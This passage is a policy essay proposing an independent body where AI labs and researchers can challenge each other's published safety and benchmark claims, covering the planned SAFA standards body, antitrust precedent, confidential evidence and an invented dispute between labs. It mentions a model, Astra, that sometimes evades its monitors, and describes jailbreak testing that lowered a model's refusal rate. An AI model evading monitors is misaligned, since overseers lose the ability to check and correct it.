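The easiest way to create a challenge body may be to attach it to the industry body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already planning. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who proposed in July that an organisation funded mostly by industry should test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms.

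### What the labs and the White House are planning

The labs hoped to launch SAFA by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had first wanted a federal role, but that a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

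According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, SAFA would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors and spell out how labs should carry out their voluntary commitments. Clear standards for those commitments would help challengers a great deal, because it is easier to prove that a lab broke a specific rule than a vague promise.

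The planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some planners doubted it had enough resources. The planners also had not set out what SAFA could do to a lab that broke its rules. None of the reports mentions a way for members to contest each other's claims, and there seems to have been no public news of SAFA since September.

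President Trump came closer to describing competitor challenges on September 29, when he announced a voluntary accord with AI companies and told reporters, "They're really going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. But under the accord, each company would check itself and hire an outsider to check it too, rather than police its competitors. The accord is a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

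The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which runs xAI. In December they agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They agreed the dates with a White House task force that the FTC's chairman helps lead (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force had already told labs in October to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so it may overlap with SAFA. The auditors' reports could be excellent evidence for a challenge body if the labs let it read them.

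### FINRA has a law behind it

SAFA would resemble FINRA but lack the laws that make FINRA powerful. As Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, every US brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals from its decisions and requires most of its directors to be independent of the industry. Members' fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget.

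Thomas, a Harvard law student, wants Congress to create the same arrangement for AI. A new agency would supervise an industry body that labs above a certain size would have to join. Each lab would have a seat on the board beside independent directors, and the agency would have the final say on rules and penalties. If a model scored above a threshold on a test of biological risk, for example, its lab would have to submit further tests before release. If it didn't, the body could suspend the model and fine the lab.

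Under Thomas's proposal, labs would regulate each other by writing rules together. Thomas doesn't describe a way for one lab to contest another's claim, but in a challenge body set up this way, a lab could not leave after losing a case, and the law would protect members from antitrust suits over their joint rules. The body could also update its testing rules quickly. For example, FINRA's minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

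Thomas argues that such rules would do little to protect the leading labs from new competitors, because building a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. The argument is less convincing for smaller developers. The Straits Times reports that the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has accused the dominant US labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

Congress is considering a different approach in the FRONTIER Act. The original bill, introduced in July, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports the audit requirement (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). A revised version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous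 models. It would rely on "independent verification organizations" for testing (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

These verifiers would see evidence that rivals can't and would not have to wait for a complaint. But they would presumably look for dangerous models, so they might not review an unfair benchmark table on a launch page. A challenge body could handle such claims and ask a verifier for help when a case required secret tests. It could also start sooner, because it doesn't need Congress to act. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act, a stronger bill that would put government evaluators inside the labs, would not take effect for 18 months.

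### When joint rules break antitrust law

Competitors take a legal risk when they write rules for their own industry. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They usually judge joint standards by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A company harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times its losses.

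Companies can face antitrust liability when they use a standard to keep out a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's electrical code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield the steel makers' side from antitrust liability. If three labs controlled SAFA's votes and wrote a standard that only their own models could meet, an excluded developer could bring a similar case.

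A challenge body that let labs' employees decide cases, or let the winners use its decisions in sales pitches, would risk being misused against competitors and held liable for it. The clearest warning comes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which publishes safety rules for boilers. An executive of McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market for a boiler safety device, sat on the committee that interpreted those rules. He helped draft a question to the society aimed at a new device from a small competitor, Hydrolevel. The committee's chairman prepared an answer that made the device sound unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the answer to discourage customers from buying the device. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the society itself was liable.

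Restrictions on advertising can break antitrust law too. A California dentists' association limited what its members could say about discounts and quality, and the FTC called the limits illegal. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that they needed closer examination because they might protect patients from misleading advertisements. By that reasoning, a challenge body could probably require evidence for the claim that a model is the safest, but a ban on all safety comparisons between models would be much harder to defend.

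The legal risk also depends on the penalty. Publishing a decision is fairly safe. Expelling a member is usually lawful unless companies need membership to compete, as they could if government departments bought only from SAFA's members. An agreement to cut off a company's supplies would be far riskier. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a company alleged that a gas association had refused to approve its burner and that utilities in the association would not supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the company sue. Google sells computing power to other labs, so it could not safely agree with SAFA's other members to withhold it from a lab that lost a challenge.

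A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection. Courts must weigh a qualifying body's benefits before ruling against it, and a body that notifies the government pays only single damages. But to qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. Three labs acting alone would struggle to show balance, and the law doesn't protect a body's members.

An agreement to slow AI development would be much harder to defend than a rule about evidence, because it would limit output. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 alleges that AI companies illegally made such an agreement. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the idea, according to The Straits Times. Supporting the same idea in public is not enough to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court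 required plaintiffs to give facts that point to an actual agreement.

If the plaintiffs can prove a deal, the companies probably can't defend it by saying it made AI safer. Engineers tried a similar defence in 1978, when they told the Supreme Court that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court answered that it is up to Congress to decide whether competition is good. This is a strong argument for Thomas's proposal that Congress allow the labs to coordinate.

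A competitor challenge carries less risk of collusion than a joint release standard because the two companies involved are opponents. But two labs could still settle and quietly agree not to challenge each other's claims. A challenge body should therefore see the terms of every settlement and be able to continue the case on its own. It should also keep its work separate from SAFA's meetings about testing, where a discussion of how long tests take could easily turn into one about release dates.

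### Evidence that a rival must not see

A lab may be able to defend a claim only with trade secrets or with details of how its model could help someone make a weapon. A challenge body could handle such evidence in three ways.

| Method | Who sees the secret material | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | An expert whom the body appoints | Internal logs and other records | The rival can't point out what the expert has missed |
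| Sealed evidence | The rival's outside lawyers and independent experts | Harnesses, settings and private coding tests | The experts can't forget what they learn, and many will want to work for a lab again |
| Third-party test | The tester | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | It takes time and can't show what the lab did in the past |

Sealed evidence makes the best use of a rival's knowledge, because people working for the rival can look for weaknesses in it. Courts use it routinely, but they can rely on a judge's power to punish anyone who leaks it. A private body would have to rely on contracts, and damages for breach can't undo the release of instructions for making a pathogen. For tests about biological and other weapons, even the rival's outside lawyers probably should not see the questions.

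A third-party test avoids much of this problem. The rival suggests what to test, the third party tests the lab's model, and both companies receive only the results. The rival contributes its expertise without learning anything dangerous. One possible tester is CAISI, which agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But a government agency may have priorities other than settling an argument between two companies. If SAFA tested models itself, it shouldn't decide challenges to its own results.

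A challenge body would need a neutral expert to examine logs of past events. If a rival disputed OpenAI's statement that it had paused workloads that lacked the required safeguards, no new test of the model could settle the dispute. The expert would have to read OpenAI's records and interview its staff.

A lab could also make its evidence harder to alter unnoticed by filing a hash of its test files with the body when it publishes a result. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone changes the file. It reveals nothing useful about the questions, but it lets an expert confirm months later that the lab has handed over the original test. A lab could still run five tests and file only the best one, unless it had to register each test before running it.

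### Which claims count, and who may contest them

NAD covers advertising, which leaves the status of system cards uncertain. A challenge body should cover any public statement of fact about a model's test results or a lab's safeguards, wherever the lab publishes it. Otherwise labs could move doubtful claims from the launch page to the card. But lawyers would then start to write the cards, and readers would learn less from them. The body could limit this by letting a lab correct an honest error within, say, ten days without a decision against it. A correction such as OpenAI's to its HealthBench scores would then end the dispute.

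Opinions about risk, such as a lab's view that the risk of catastrophe is "low", need a narrower rule. The panel would decide only whether the lab accurately stated the basis for its opinion and whether it left out important evidence against it, not whether the opinion is correct.

Restricting complaints to rivals would limit the number of cases and ensure that most challengers understood the technology. But rivals have little reason to file over flaws they share, so the body should also accept complaints from researchers and open cases itself. Researchers could be slow, mistaken or secretly working for a competitor. The body could ask them to disclose who funds them and to give a specific reason for doubting the claim. It could then waive the fee for any complaint that meets these requirements.

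The body's own cases would bring in no filing fees, so an annual levy on members, based on revenue, should pay for them.

### Who decides, and who has to prove what

The people who understand AI evaluations best mostly work for the labs, used to work for them or hope to, so it is difficult to find experts without a conflict of interest. According to 李, SAFA's candidates for scientific adviser included Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He would be well qualified to judge a safety test, but could not credibly decide a case about OpenAI.

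A panel of three could include an expert in testing models, a specialist in the subject of the claim and someone experienced in judging how readers interpret statements. None of them should work for a lab or own shares in one, and former employees should wait at least a year before serving. Stricter rules would make the panels more independent but leave fewer people to serve on them. Thomas suggests that labs lend staff to the committees that write audit rules. That seems reasonable for general rules but not for deciding a case against a competitor.

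The lab should have to prove its claim, as an advertiser does at NAD, since it chose to publish the claim and holds the evidence. If the claim is about a commitment, the rival should first have to produce specific evidence, such as a whistleblower's statement or two published documents that contradict each other, so that rivals don't file complaints just to see a lab's internal logs.

When a lab fails to prove a claim, the decision should say that the lab "did not provide enough evidence", unless the panel has found the claim false. This distinction matters more for claims about safety than for claims about toothpaste, because a hospital that reads that a safeguard has failed might switch to a model with a worse one.

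### Deadlines for models that last eleven weeks

A full Standard case at NAD can outlast the model it concerns. A challenge body could be much faster by requiring labs to assemble their evidence before they publish a claim. When the evidence is public, it might give the lab five days to answer and the panel ten more to decide. A case that needs a third-party test might take 40 days. Appeals should be quick, and the lab should not be able to keep using the claim while one is pending.

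Such deadlines would be hard on a small developer without a legal department, and a rushed panel would make more mistakes. The body could give small companies extra time. It could also publish a provisional decision and correct it on appeal, which is less harmful than leaving a false safety claim in place until the model is retired.

The rules must also cover what happens when a challenge is not decided by its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposal for pre-release government testing that would let a developer release its model if CAISI did not finish in time. The strength of the check would then depend on CAISI's capacity. A challenge body could avoid this by making the lab withdraw the claim if the lab caused the delay. If the body caused the delay, the claim could stay, with a notice that a challenge was pending.

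### Sanctions, and labs that stay outside

The basic penalty should be a prominent correction. The lab would post it at the top of the launch page and the system card for as long as it sells the model, and would send it to business customers who received the original claim. Fines are less useful because a fine that a small developer could survive would not deter Google, and a larger one might drive Google out of a voluntary body.

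Sanctions also have to cover similar claims about a lab's later models. Otherwise the lab could comply with every decision by releasing a new model and repeating the claim about it. After a lab lost a challenge, the body could require it to submit its evidence before making the same kind of claim about any model during the next year. This would slow the lab's announcements, which would probably hurt it more than a fine. If a lab ignored a decision, the body could suspend its right to file challenges, publicize its refusal and send the case to a state attorney general.

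None of this forces a lab to join. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be among the first companies SAFA evaluates, but could be added later if their models became capable enough. The membership rules were also unsettled. A challenge body should still hear complaints about non-members' claims, as NAD does, and invite those labs to respond on the same terms as members. It would have little power over a lab that refused, but a customer choosing between two models might notice that only one company had defended its figures.

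Performance scores would be easier to check for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A rival can run the exact published version, remove its safeguards and perform tests that would be impossible on a closed model. Safety claims would be harder to interpret, because a user can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything. A developer might truthfully report that the original version refuses 99% of dangerous requests, but that figure would be nearly irrelevant to anyone who wants to misuse the model. The body could require the developer to name the version it tested and disclose how easily users can remove the safeguards.

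Including these developers would also help with the antitrust problem. If a body published findings against open-weight models but gave their makers no part in writing its rules, it would look a lot like the cartel that Cohere's chief executive described.

### An invented case, from filing to remedy

Suppose a lab called Alder launches a model and announces that the model refuses 99% of dangerous biology requests, "the best of any frontier model". A week later, a competitor called Birch files a challenge against both the 99% figure and the claim to be the best. The challenge body announces the case the same day without taking a side.

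Birch can successfully challenge the second half with little more than public evidence. A footnote on Alder's launch page shows that Alder tested an older version of Birch's model, although Birch had released a new one ten days before. That alone means Alder had no evidence that its model beat every frontier model.

Alder must also show that its lead over the old model was real. Within five days it submits a list of which requests each model refused, without the text of the requests. Out of 1,000, Alder's model refused 990 and Birch's 986. The evidence for a real lead is strongest if both models failed to refuse the same ten requests and Birch's failed to refuse four more. Even then, if the models were equally good, all four extra failures would fall on the same model, either Alder's or Birch's, 12.5% of the time. That is above the usual 5% limit, so Alder can't rule out luck.

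Birch also buys access to Alder's model and asks it 500 ordinary questions from university biology courses. The model refuses 60 of them, or 12%. A model that refused every question about biology would score 100% on Alder's test, so a high score doesn't by itself show that a model is the best at separating dangerous requests from harmless ones.

Fifteen days after the filing, the panel recommends that Alder drop the claim "the best of any frontier model". It reaches this recommendation without having to decide which model is best.

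Checking the 99% figure requires privileged access. Birch tried its own dangerous questions and got a lower refusal rate, but Alder replies that Birch's questions were different. Alder can't publish its questions because they amount to a list of things a bioterrorist would want to know. The body therefore appoints a tester with experience in biosecurity. Birch sends the tester a list of methods people use to get around safeguards, and Alder provides the test and the exact version of the model that customers use.

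The tester reruns Alder's 1,000 requests and gets 988 refusals, close enough to the original 990. But the tester finds that none of the requests disguised its purpose. When the tester tries 400 requests that use well-known jailbreaks, the model refuses only 352, or 88%.

So Alder reported its result accurately, but its claim could still mislead readers, because someone seeking help with a biological weapon would not stop after one refusal. Forty days after the filing, the panel finds that Alder has evidence for "refused 99% of direct requests in our test" but not for the broader claim. It recommends that Alder change the wording and disclose the result for jailbreaks. The panel publishes the numbers in its decision but withholds the questions and the jailbreaks that worked.

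Alder corrects the launch page and the system card, and notifies its business customers. For the next year, it must submit its evidence before publishing another refusal rate. Birch receives no money and may not use the decision in its advertising.

If Alder had refused the tester access, the panel would have found the 99% figure unsupported, even though the rerun would have confirmed it. Birch would have won, and no one would have learned about the jailbreaks. The privileged access helped Alder keep an accurate figure and gave the public the most important information, which was that the jailbreaks existed.

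### Capture, marketing and silence

Critics would say that the labs will control any body they pay for. 李 quotes a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubted that such organisations solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new institution in response to public worries. Thomas replies that tech companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would at least make their influence public. That is a good reason to prefer a supervised body to none, but a weaker defence of SAFA, which would have no supervisor.

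Thomas also mentions a 1994 scandal that suggests a better safeguard. Two finance professors noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices for many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The dealers' self-regulator had not stopped it, and the SEC later required more outsiders on the self-regulator's governing board. The professors found the pattern because the prices were public. A challenge body should therefore publish enough of its evidence for researchers to check its decisions, and should also let them file complaints.

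Labs might also file challenges to embarrass a competitor just before a big launch or a share sale. A ban on using decisions in advertising would help, although AT&T's television campaign showed that such a ban is hard to enforce. The body could also examine the challenger's own equivalent claim in every case. If Birch challenged Alder's refusal rate, for example, Birch would have to defend its own. This would discourage frivolous complaints, but also some good ones, since a lab with weak evidence for its own claim would avoid challenging a rival's. It seems better to examine the challenger's claim only if the other lab asks.

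The hardest objection to answer is that labs would publish less. Rivals can challenge a detailed description of an unusual safety test much more easily than a claim like "our safest model yet", so over time the most open labs could face the most challenges. California's disclosure law sets a minimum for large developers, but a summary can satisfy it without the numbers that outsiders need.

A challenge body could reduce this problem by having its members agree on a short list of results that every launch must include, such as how often the model resists jailbreaks. It would mark any missing result as "not reported". It could also treat "our safest model yet" as a factual claim that needs evidence, so that labs couldn't avoid challenges by being vague. It could dismiss complaints that use a lab's own disclosure of a weakness against it, unless the lab had contradicted that disclosure elsewhere.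 OpenAI could then continue to admit that Astra sometimes evades its monitors without a competitor being able to win a complaint simply by citing that admission.

These rules would protect the most common kinds of results, but they would do less for results from a test no other lab has tried, because its designers can't yet know all its faults. The body could exempt such a test from challenge if the lab labeled it "exploratory" and kept the result off its launch page and out of its sales material. Some labs would misuse the label, but losing the results would be worse.
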